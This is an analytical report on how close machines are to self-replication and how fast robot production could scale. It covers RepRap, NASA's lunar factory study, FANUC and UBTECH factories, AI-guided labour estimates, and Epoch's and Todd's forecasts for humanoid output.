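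Nine tasks that had failed without the custom printed part succeeded with it, most of them at the hardest level. Nearly all the other parts, including all the motors, were ready-made.

### RepRap, a printer that prints printer parts

A production system's closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that it can make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* explains that full closure requires a factory to make all its components and every tool needed to make them.

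RepRap, which began at the University of Bath in 2004, is the best-documented attempt to apply this idea to a small machine. Adrian Bowyer and colleagues designed a filament printer that makes its own plastic parts. A person buys the other parts and assembles the copy. Bowyer compared this to flowers and bees, because people help the printer reproduce and it makes useful objects for them in return. The team rejected printing methods that need a laser because a printer was unlikely to be able to make one.

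In May 2008, a RepRap 3D printer built with parts printed by another RepRap made its first part, a belt tensioner. Jones and colleagues report that the copy worked as well as the original.

The share of its own parts that the printer makes depends on what counts as a part. Fasteners account for 73% of the parts, and the printer makes 48% of the remaining 27%, or 13% of the total. Some users replaced the ball bearings with plain sleeves, which raised the 48% to 57%. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) estimates that this share could reach 94% if the printer also had tools for resin, flexible plastic and a conductive alloy. The other 6% would include the motors.

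RepRap also shows that printing is a small part of the time needed to copy a machine. The second version needed 1,110 millilitres of printed parts and could produce about 19 millilitres an hour, so printing a full set took about 58 hours. Jones and colleagues estimate that the number of RepRaps and similar machines grew from four to about 4,500 in two and a half years. The number therefore doubled roughly every three months, which is nearly 40 times as long as it took to print the parts. The rest of the time presumably went on buying parts, assembling them and finding people who wanted a printer. Many of the 4,500 also weren't made by other RepRaps, since companies sold similar printers with laser-cut frames.

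### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team studied how a whole factory could copy itself on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would run on sunlight and lunar soil. Robots would dig up the soil, a chemical plant would extract metals and other materials from it, and other machines would make and assemble the parts. The factory was supposed to produce its own weight in new machinery every year. Freitas and Zachary (1981), two members of the project, say the one-year figure was a trial value and call the figures for the factory's components crude estimates.

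The factory would have made most of its parts by casting. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, describes a robot that would shape plaster moulds for molten aluminium, and other machines that would cut with lasers, deposit thin films of metal and draw out insulating fibres. If a typical part weighed 100 grams, the seed would contain about a million parts, and the robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds for a year. A separate seven-ton plant would make the chips.

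Making the design complete is difficult because every machine added to fill a gap has parts that must also be made. Suppose making each part requires adding, on average, half a new part to the machinery. Those new parts then require half as many new parts in turn, and so on, so the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2 times the original number. With an average of 0.9 new parts, the total is ten times the original. With an average of one or more, the total grows without limit and full closure is impossible.

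The last few percent also require the most raw material. The team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to obtain the chemical elements it needed. It could get over 90% of them, by weight, from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, but almost 3,000 kilograms for one that used the same 84 elements as American industry.

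NASA therefore suggested that it could be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10%, which engineers call "vitamin parts". Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put the imported share at 4% to 10%. At those rates, each ton sent from Earth would support 10 to 25 tons of new factory, but growth would stop if the shipments ended.

The team never proved that the factory could make all its parts. A complete parts list would have taken tens of thousands of hours, so the team argued from the kinds of part found in ordinary machines. AI agents could probably do much of the work of making that list today, and could also look for designs that use fewer kinds of part. The result would still be an untested plan, and RoboBuilder's first 15 robots show how badly such plans can fail when built.

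### Why motors, bearings, magnets and chips are left over

The parts RepRap doesn't make for itself overlap with NASA's vitamin parts because some components need a precision or a combination of materials that general-purpose machines can't easily provide.

A ball bearing runs smoothly because its hard steel balls are almost perfectly round, with errors often well below a thousandth of a millimetre, but RepRap positions its nozzle only to within a tenth of a millimetre. A metal printer can make a rough steel ring, which other machines then have to harden and grind. Printed parts for the reducers in robot joints need the same finishing.

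Motors are hard to print because they combine copper wire, very thin insulation, stacked steel sheets and usually magnets. A printer that could handle all these materials would still have to pack the copper as tightly as a winding machine does. To make the strongest magnets, manufacturers line up tiny crystals in a magnetic field before they press and heat the powder. Printing the magnets by melting the powder with a laser would destroy that alignment.

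Chips are the most extreme case. Their smallest features are tens of nanometres wide or less, at least ten thousand times narrower than RepRap's half-millimetre nozzle. Making chips takes extremely pure materials and some of the most complicated machines in existence, which have long supply chains.

AI can reduce the need for some of these parts, for example by designing a machine that works with plain bearings or fewer motors. Better printers will make more of the rest. But a printer that could make everything would have to do the work of a foundry, a grinding shop, a winding machine and a chip factory, and would probably do most of it more slowly.

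A whole industry can achieve closure much more easily than a single machine can. Jones and colleagues note that a well-equipped machine shop can already make the parts for another, and industry as a whole makes all its own machines, with people's help. The smallest set of machines that could do this without people was unknown in 1980, and work on RepRap and RoboBuilder has not identified it.

3D printing is therefore one tool among several rather than a general route to self-replication. It is most useful for prototypes, spare parts and complicated shapes, and for making tools that faster processes can use. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a lunar factory that relies on casting because castings can be used to make new moulds, and those moulds to make more castings, whereas a laser-based 3D printer would have to reproduce its laser. A printer can still help such a factory start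 quickly. Printing the pattern for a gearbox housing might take a day, and workers or robots could then use it to shape hundreds of plaster moulds.

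## What can AI change in factories that still depend on people?

AI can already help factories schedule work, catch defects, keep machines running and program robot arms. It could also guide factory workers, which would raise output without new robots. Forethought roughly estimates that this guidance, together with better-run firms and more manual workers, could increase physical production tenfold. The estimate probably double-counts some gains and overstates others, and a two- to threefold increase is easier to defend.

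### How a factory divides the work

Fixed machines do work that stays the same. A stamping press or a moulding machine makes one shape very quickly until somebody changes the tool. Industrial arms weld, paint and move parts between machines, usually where each part arrives in a predictable place.

Assembly Magazine's *Lights out automation fact or fiction* cites a finding that people still perform 72% of manufacturing tasks. The study is several years old, and one of the two companies behind it, Drishti, sold software for analysing manual assembly. The figure also doesn't account for how long each task takes.

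Changeovers are one reason factories still depend on people. To switch a machine to a new product, a worker may have to fit different tools, load another program, make a few trial parts and measure them. An hour of this hardly matters before a run of 10,000 parts, but it may take longer than the production itself if the customer wants only 20. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) describes how staff at Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes pneumatic parts in many small batches, set up the machines and check the first parts during the day shift, then leave the machines running all night and all weekend.

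Factories also still depend on people to handle soft parts such as cables, which, unlike steel brackets, bend differently each time a robot picks them up. The Japanese company Yazaki, whose group employs 218,566 people, makes wire harnesses, the bundles of cables that connect a car's electrical parts. According to Response.jp's *矢崎総業の新拠点「Innovation Hub* (2026), Yazaki doesn't expect robots to fully replace its skilled workers yet, even with vision-language-action models. It is trying out humanoid robots on simple repetitive jobs, such as picking parts and putting together kits, and hopes to introduce robots that reproduce skilled work in 2029 or 2030.

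Breakdowns also require people. A machine may stop because of a worn bearing, a loose cable or a wrong number in its program. Someone has to find the cause, often by taking off covers and feeling for loose parts, and then make the repair in a cramped space. Each fault is rare, so automating its repair seldom pays. This helps explain why one expert told Assembly Magazine that removing the last 30% of operators is inherently expensive.

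### Robots have built robots since 2001

A few factories have largely removed people from production. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has run a "dark factory" near Mount Fuji since 2001, where robots assemble other robots. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes it as operating without lights, heat or human supervision. Machine Design repeats an estimate that the factory builds 50 robots a day and can run unattended for up to 30 days.

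In FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories*, people still do some of the assembly. Robots handle every step in making servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a robot's motors, from mounting the circuit boards to testing. But workers assemble the heavy parts of moulding machines together with collaborative robots, arms designed to work safely beside people, and also help assemble the spindles of machine tools. FANUC Europe's president said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that only a handful of people work in some of the plants. Most people in FANUC's factories are engineers, who get an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong.

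FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* shows how much engineering this takes. The factory machines metal parts for robots, using 13 groups of equipment that each have four to six machine tools and four to six robot arms. One robot picks raw parts out of a jumbled pile with a magnet or suction. Another uses a camera to find the part, adjusts its gripper to the part's size, and places the part in a machine tool. After machining, a large arm holds the part while a small one removes the rough edges, and a conveyor takes finished parts to the robot factory next door. If a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of stopping, because even a small stoppage would need a person. FANUC says that visual inspection and screw inspection are still hard to automate.

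FANUC has also automated some changeovers. At its *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, machines swap the jaws that grip the metal in a lathe. This is practical because FANUC designs both the motors and the machines that make them, so its engineers know in advance which parts the jaws must hold.

Robots have therefore been making robots for a quarter of a century, but only in a narrow form, and this hasn't led to runaway growth. Around 2021, FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month, according to IFR's *FANUC produces 750000th robot*, so the estimate of 50 a day must describe an earlier period or only part of the company. FANUC had just over 4,000 robots in its own factories, so they helped to make roughly twice their own number every month. It could have made 11,000 a month but presumably lacked the orders. Even with unlimited orders, these robots could do only the steps that engineers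 had prepared for them, and couldn't build another factory or mine the metal for it.

### What AI can improve before better robots arrive

Planning may be the cheapest thing to improve. Suppose five workers assemble a pump one after another, and their steps take 10, 8, 8, 7 and 7 minutes. The slowest step sets the pace, so the line finishes six pumps an hour. If a planner can divide the same 40 minutes of work evenly, each step takes 8 minutes and the line finishes 7.5 pumps an hour, 25% more with the same people and machines.

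Real factory schedules are hard to plan because orders change, parts arrive late and some jobs need the same machine. Software can search through far more arrangements than a person can, for example by grouping jobs that use the same tools to avoid changeovers. Scheduling also depends on how much stock a factory holds. Yazaki is replacing stock decisions based on experience with calculated levels, which it planned to use across its Japanese factories from 2026.

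Engineers can test such plans on a simulated copy of the plant. The copy includes the machines, carts and shelves, and the time each operation takes, so engineers can simulate a day's production, see where parts pile up, and move a workstation before it is installed. FANUC has connected its simulation software to NVIDIA's for this purpose, and FANUC America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (2026) says that testing a whole line before installation cuts the time and cost of getting it running. If the copy leaves out jammed parts and late deliveries, the plan that performs best in simulation may work badly in the factory.

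Once production is running, software can adjust the process. As a cutting tool wears down, the parts it makes slowly drift from the right size. At Fabco-Air, a robot passes each finished part to a camera system that measures it, and the machine shifts the tool to compensate. If a tool breaks during the night, the system can stop the machine or set the bad parts aside. Simple rules are enough for this, but AI would probably add more where the causes of a defect are less obvious, as in moulding, where temperature, pressure and damp material can all produce similar flaws.

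AI can also predict breakdowns. Toby Walsh's *Beyond chatbots* gives the example of measuring the metal in a machine's oil. Bearings shed metal as they wear, so a company can detect the wear and replace a bearing at a convenient time before it fails. Diagnosis is improving too. In 2023 a FANUC manager told *Machine Design* that nobody had built a system that turns a maintenance diagram into code for the machine. Today's coding agents could probably write much of that code, but a person would still have to do physical repairs such as replacing a bearing.

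Faster programming may matter most for small companies. A company that needs 50 brackets will make them by hand if an engineer needs two days to program a robot arm for the job, but the arm may be worth using if an AI agent can write the program in an hour. FANUC is developing a system that turns spoken instructions into robot code. In May, FANUC America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI Through Collaboration with Google* (2026) announced an AI agent that operates the company's robots and reported that more than 1,000 robots had shipped for AI-related uses since December. That is still a small number for a company that made about 8,000 robots a month five years earlier.

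AI can also make an arm more reliable at a job it already does. Yaskawa, another Japanese robot maker, uses AI-equipped arms to assemble other AI robots in a factory that reached full operation in July 2026. When an arm fails to fasten a screw, it tries again by itself. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that this raised the success rate from 99% to more than 99.9%.

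Walsh expects software of this kind to spread sooner than new robots, because copying a program costs almost nothing while every robot costs money to build and maintain. He is probably right about the order, but factories still have to connect their old machines and test the changes. Some large gains need very little AI. Athena 3D, a printing company in Arizona, used to leave its 3D printers idle at night because nobody was there to remove the finished parts. It installed a robot arm to change the print beds, and its technicians say they now make twice as many parts.

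### Could AI-directed workers produce ten times as much?

Forethought's tenfold estimate for AI-directed human labour comes from multiplying three gains: workers become about twice as productive, firms become about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles. That makes 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

The estimate for workers comes from differences within firms, where the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. AI might help the rest catch up by telling them what the best workers know, but some of the difference comes from strength, stamina and steady hands, which advice can't supply. Making a worker faster also doesn't always raise output. In the pump example, doubling the speed of someone whose step takes 7 minutes adds nothing, because the 10-minute step still limits the line.

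Evidence from other jobs points to a smaller gain. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites research showing that AI raised the productivity of customer support staff by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. The gain in factories may be smaller still, because a language model can write a support agent's whole answer, but a mechanic has to carry out its advice by hand. The randomised trials described in *AI and jobs* (2025) involve groups such as consultants, web developers and customer service agents, so they provide little evidence about manual work.

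Yazaki is trying something closer to what Forethought has in mind. Its skilled workers wear bands that record how they use their arm muscles, and the company hopes to pass their technique on to younger staff, according to News On Japan's *Yazaki Opens Physical AI Research Hub*. Another system uses a camera to track workers' necks, shoulders and elbows and scores the strain in real time. These are still trials. A convincing test would give AI guidance to randomly chosen production lines and compare their output of good parts with that of the other lines over several months.

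The result would also depend on how a company used the guidance. *From Automation to Augmentation* argues that a firm whose workers can see the AI's reasons, overrule it and correct it will be more productive than one whose workers simply receive instructions. This seems especially likely in a factory, where a wrong instruction could go to a thousand people and the person holding the part may be the first to notice the mistake.

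The threefold gain for firms is the weakest of the three. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, but AI could quickly copy only the part of their lead that comes from planning. FANUC's lead comes largely from thousands of robots and long experience, and a rival with excellent AI planning would still have to buy the machines. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a sheet metal factory that opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation, and FANUC is still improving it. Some firms also look more productive only because they can charge more for a popular product.

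Suppose better equipment and products make the best firms twice as productive, and better planning makes them another 1.5 times as productive. Together these produce the threefold gap, but without new investment AI could supply only the 1.5-fold gain from planning. Some of that gain may come from having better workers, which the first factor already includes.

The last factor assumes that AI takes over many office jobs and that enough of those workers move into manual work to double the manual workforce. They would be novices, and novices gained the most from AI in customer support, so AI guidance could make the switch much easier. A factory with one day shift could put the new workers on a night shift using the same machines, but a factory that already runs around the clock would need more machines. In a standard economic model in which labour earns 60% of income, doubling the workforce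 without adding equipment multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

| Source of gain | Forethought | More cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.14 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Combined | 12, rounded to about 10 | about 2.6 |

The cautious column is an illustration. Its first figure comes from customer support, and its second is a guess. It also leaves out the possibility, which Forethought allows for, that AI guidance could make people better than today's best workers. Still, even 2.6 times would be an enormous change, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 32 years to expand that much.

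Such a gain would happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently. To keep growing quickly after that, factories would need robots to take over the jobs people still do.

### Humanoids that carry parts for other humanoids

The Chinese company UBTECH has begun using humanoid robots for some of the work of building humanoid robots at its Liuzhou factory, which started production on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH's Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 unstack and stack boxes, load materials and carry parts alongside human staff. UBTECH showed the wheeled Y1 stacking boxes when it launched the robot in June, according to Gasgoo. The robots use 3D vision to handle boxes that have shifted and stacks that vary (张 and 刘, 2026, *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*).

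The humanoids supply the assembly area, but other equipment and people put the robots together. Final assembly uses collaborative arms, powered lifting aids and rotating worktables. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* notes that special machines, arms and people still do much of the precision assembly. Each new humanoid has more than 2,000 screws of over 50 kinds, and a separate system sets the torque for each screw and records the result. If that system succeeded 99% of the time, as Yaskawa's arms did at first, about 20 screws in every robot would need attention, compared with about two at 99.9%.

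The humanoids share even the carrying with driverless carts and forklifts. Outside suppliers make many of the components, and a UBTECH vice president told Global Times in *‘Robots building robots’* that mass-producing the complex ones would be extremely difficult without China's supply chain. UBTECH doesn't break down the working hours, but the humanoids clearly do only a small share of the factory's work, and a much smaller share of all the work that goes into making a humanoid. People with trolleys could probably replace them.

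The factory's speed is also still a target. UBTECH designed it to finish a robot every 10 minutes and to make more than 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, less than a year of single eight-hour shifts, so the factory could make several times as many by running day and night. UBTECH doesn't yet have enough customers to need that. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, which the new factory could make in about four working weeks. But that was about 20 times as many as a year earlier, and a few more years of such growth would raise sales to many times what the factory could make.

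## How fast could robot production grow once robots are useful?

If robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, factories could probably be making between 1.5 and 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, up from the 50,000 to 60,000 they are on course to make in 2026. The research group Epoch AI based this range on how fast production grew in past emergencies and a count of the factories and components that robots need. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that production could reach a billion robots a year within about five years if car factories switched to making them. The supply of precision gearboxes would have to grow about 2,000-fold for that to happen.

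### What factories make now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch's study, give these estimates for 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
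| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the number of humanoids kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend. It started from a few hundred robots, and orders from a few universities and theme parks can double a number that small several times. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity, so the trend doesn't show how many robots a factory owner would buy to do a job. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because customers already use them for inspection and security.

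Growth has stayed fast in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 or more shipped in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about 3.1 times the 2025 figure. At that rate, shipments double every seven months or slightly more.

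These counts are rough. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted only 19,100 humanoids in the first half, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) cites a Chinese industry group that counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The groups probably define "humanoid" differently, so a doubling time calculated from a mix of their figures would mean little.

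### Capacity, output, sales and use

A factory's capacity can be far higher than its output. The American company Agility Robotics has a plant in Oregon designed to make up to 10,000 robots a year. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility has built about ten of its latest model, and that the company sold no robots in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $174,362.

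Tesla has installed most of an even larger production line in California, which could make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the work there in October as "early production" and said it would probably take a year or longer to reach the full rate. Tesla hasn't published how many robots it has made. The first ones will practise tasks to produce training data, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

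Orders can also exceed deliveries. 1X (2026), which makes the home robot NEO, says customers reserved its entire first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. When its California factory opened in April, the first robots went to the company's own laboratory and test homes.

The companies producing humanoid robots in volume are Chinese. AGIBOT had built 20,000 robots in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint reports that AGIBOT shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of the year and its rival Unitree shipped more than 7,000. The American company Figure has delivered just over 350 of its latest model, but it raised production from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days.

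Few of the robots that companies ship do productive work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and data collection. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, about 4,000 robots in total. Smart Analytics Global classes over 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial, but "commercial" could include robots rented out for dance performances. According to iDNES.cz's *Roboti už běhají, zvládnou i kung-fu. O budoucnosti ale rozhodnou jejich ruce*, Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 and that only a few thousand were really working.

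Governments pay for some humanoid robots. The Reuters investigation *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) describes a training centre in southern China with more than 100 humanoids, where trainers guide some of them through jobs such as packaging noodles. A regional government paid $18 million for the robots and related equipment. The centre hopes to sell the training data to factories, but staff told Reuters it had no clear way to make a profit.

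### What past emergencies suggest

Robot production would reach millions a year only if many more buyers needed robots for real work. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become good enough for this work, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. They look at earlier cases in which demand for a complicated product jumped, and compare the yearly growth multiplier (one year's output divided by the previous year's) before and after each jump. The last column is the multiplier after the jump divided by the one before.

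| Case | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

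Denain and Rivière take their range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases most like robotics, which leaves out the highest result, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. Rubber production grew so fast partly because the US started with almost no synthetic rubber industry, and building one still took four years of wartime effort. Drones had the lowest result, but production still grew from small workshops to more than 2 million a year.

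To apply the range to humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5 times a year, and that production reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. If demand then jumped, production would grow between 3.5 times (2.5 × 1.4) and 5.5 times (2.5 × 2.2) a year. After three years at those rates, it would reach between 9 and 34 million a year, close to the 10 to 30 million they report. For quadrupeds, the same method gives doubling times of five to eight months.

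The starting point looks reasonable so far. Robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of 64,000, and doubling every nine months from there would bring the rate to about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

Robot production could grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Replacing manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would have stronger reasons to solve each problem quickly. But wartime governments could order a carmaker to build tanks, whereas a robot company would have to persuade its suppliers.

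### How long a robot factory takes

Denain and Rivière separately estimate how quickly companies could add factories and components, because past growth rates also don't show what would run out first. They use car plants as a guide to construction time because assembling a car is more like assembling a humanoid than most factory work is. Tesla took 8 months from breaking ground in Shanghai to making trial cars. With unlimited money, a robot factory in China might take 6 to 9 months, compared with the more usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries it would take at least two years, although an American company could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

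Tesla has converted a car line in California to make robots. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May 2026. Tesla cleared the equipment in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, and announced the start of robot production in October. The conversion therefore took less than six months, slightly faster than Epoch's estimate. But Tesla expects going from the first robots to full production, which has only just begun, to take at least twice as long.

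Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space robots need using Agility's plant, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They cut the target by 40% because company targets tend to be optimistic. That leaves about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, almost the same as the 0.1 cars per square foot that car factories make. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

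Epoch's estimate is weak because Agility has never come close to its target. 1X claims a capacity of 10,000 robots in 58,000 square feet, nearly twice the density Epoch estimated, even though it also makes motors and batteries there. 1X hasn't shown it can reach this rate either.

Denain and Rivière expect the 20 factories to need about 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. The estimate for running them may be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its plant, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Larger factories would presumably need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 workers would probably not be a hard limit in China, where tens of millions of people work in manufacturing.

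### The gearbox limit

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, so even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, are much scarcer.

The humanoid in Epoch's calculation has six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips. Manufacturers make about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. It also has four cycloidal reducers, and manufacturers make about 2 million of those a year, which is also enough for 500,000 humanoids. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but only about ten times the number expected for 2026. The real limit is lower because industrial arms and other machines also need reducers.

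If reducers became plentiful, other parts would soon run short. The table shows how many humanoids today's supply of each part would be enough for if no other industry used it, and how much that supply would have to grow to make 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
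| Strain wave reducers (compact, for wrists and fingers) | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2 times |

Denain and Rivière think the limits for sensors, screws and motors are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about how many of these parts they make. Some reducers may also be missing from the count. Unitree makes more than 90% of its core components itself, including reducers, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026).

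The number of reducers per robot could change too. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers copied it, each humanoid might need three times as many reducers. But a humanoid on wheels needs fewer because it has no legs, and simple grippers are often enough in warehouses and light manufacturing, which may well be the first large markets.

Reducers are also much easier to make than computer chips, because they need accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect supply to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand did surge, they think supply could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

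### Epoch's range for 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits to estimate how many robots the world could be making by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of fast growth for humanoids and quadrupeds. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, especially with reducers, and probably robots with simple hands. Quadrupeds could reach 8 to 15 million. Drones could reach 100 to 200 million because small workshops can make them without waiting for a large factory to be built.

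Market researchers who don't assume a sudden jump expect far fewer humanoids. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 in 2030, a third of the low end of Epoch's range. Even 10 million a year would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

Denain and Rivière assume throughout that ordinary managers, engineers and factory workers run the expansion. They leave out help from superintelligent AI and mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to matter after the first few waves of production.

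Companies are also building factories before demand arrives, which could save some of the year that Epoch allows for construction. Besides Tesla and 1X, the Chinese carmaker XPeng has opened an automated humanoid line and plans mass production by the end of 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls*). If robots became useful in 2027, idle lines could start filling orders within weeks and continue until they ran out of reducers. Some lines might need refitting first, because they may have been built for a different robot from the one that proves useful.

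### A billion robots from car factories

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 when the world makes about 10,000 a year, and assumes that the cost falls 20% each time production doubles, as it did for solar panels. After ten doublings, production is about 1,000 times higher and the cost is $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $11,000. Todd thinks it could eventually fall to around $2,000, because a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car.

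An $11,000 robot that works continuously for three years costs about 42 cents an hour. Repairs might double that, and electricity adds about 3 cents. Todd expects demand for about a billion robots a year if they can replace workers for under a dollar an hour.

Recent prices suggest that his cost assumption isn't too optimistic. China Daily reports that the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 yuan (roughly $24,000) in the first nine months of 2025. At 20% per doubling, that drop would take five to six doublings. But some of the drop probably came from selling smaller models, and a robot that can replace a worker may need better hands than the ones Unitree sells.

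Todd estimates potential robot production from the total weight of cars made each year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If converted car factories could produce half that weight in humanoids of about 80 kilograms each, they would make about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years, since carmakers switched to tanks and aircraft within a few years in the Second World War. Converting only half the factories, so that the rest could keep making cars, would still give more than 400 million robots a year.

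Todd presents this as a rough estimate and says it could take much longer. Without the car factories, production that doubled every year would take about 17 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion.

A commenter on his essay, apparently with experience in manufacturing, argued that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on suppliers that make seats, pumps and motors, and a shortage of any one part can stop production. The commenter also thought cars were simple compared with humanoids, which pack many precise joints into a small space and need careful calibration. He or she expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

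Twenty years now looks too long, given that AGIBOT has already built 20,000 humanoids. But Tesla's experience supports the point about suppliers. On the company's second-quarter investor call in 2026, Musk said Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever scaled up because everything in it is new. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but for Optimus it had to build up a supply chain or make the parts itself. Musk also expects a shortage of AI chips unless Tesla builds its own chip factory.

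### Why the estimates differ a hundredfold

Todd's figure of one billion also excludes any help from advanced AI, so AI doesn't explain the gap. He separately guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster.

Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many robots a converted car factory could make. Todd compares robots and cars by weight and gets about nine robots for every car. Epoch's figures, based on floor space, give slightly less than one. Converting every car factory in the world would therefore produce about 840 million robots a year using Todd's ratio, but only about 80 million using Epoch's. Tesla's plan is closer to Todd's assumption. The line that Optimus replaced could make about 100,000 cars a year, and Tesla wants to make a million robots a year in the same space.

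Epoch's range is also for three years after demand jumps, while Todd allows about five. If production grew from Epoch's 5 to 10 million by a factor of 3.5 to 5.5 a year for two more years, it would reach roughly 60 to 300 million.

Components are the largest problem for Todd's estimate, because it compares by weight and so treats a kilogram of car door as equal to a kilogram of gearbox. Building a billion humanoids a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, at six per robot, which is 2,000 times what the world makes now. Batteries would also run short, because a billion robots a year would use every battery the world currently makes if each carried a two-kilowatt-hour battery. That battery would run a robot for less than seven hours at the power Todd gives for Optimus.

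The growth rate would also be higher than in any of Epoch's cases. Going from 50,000 humanoids in 2026 to a billion five years later means multiplying production by more than seven every year. In the fastest case, American synthetic rubber, production grew 4.65-fold a year.

Epoch's range is therefore the better guide to the first three years, and Todd's billion is closer to what the car industry's size might allow once suppliers had caught up. Tesla's factory should soon provide better evidence on floor space and suppliers. Musk is aiming for 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is about a million a year, twice as many as today's entire supply of planetary reducers would allow at six per robot.

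## In what order would these technologies arrive?

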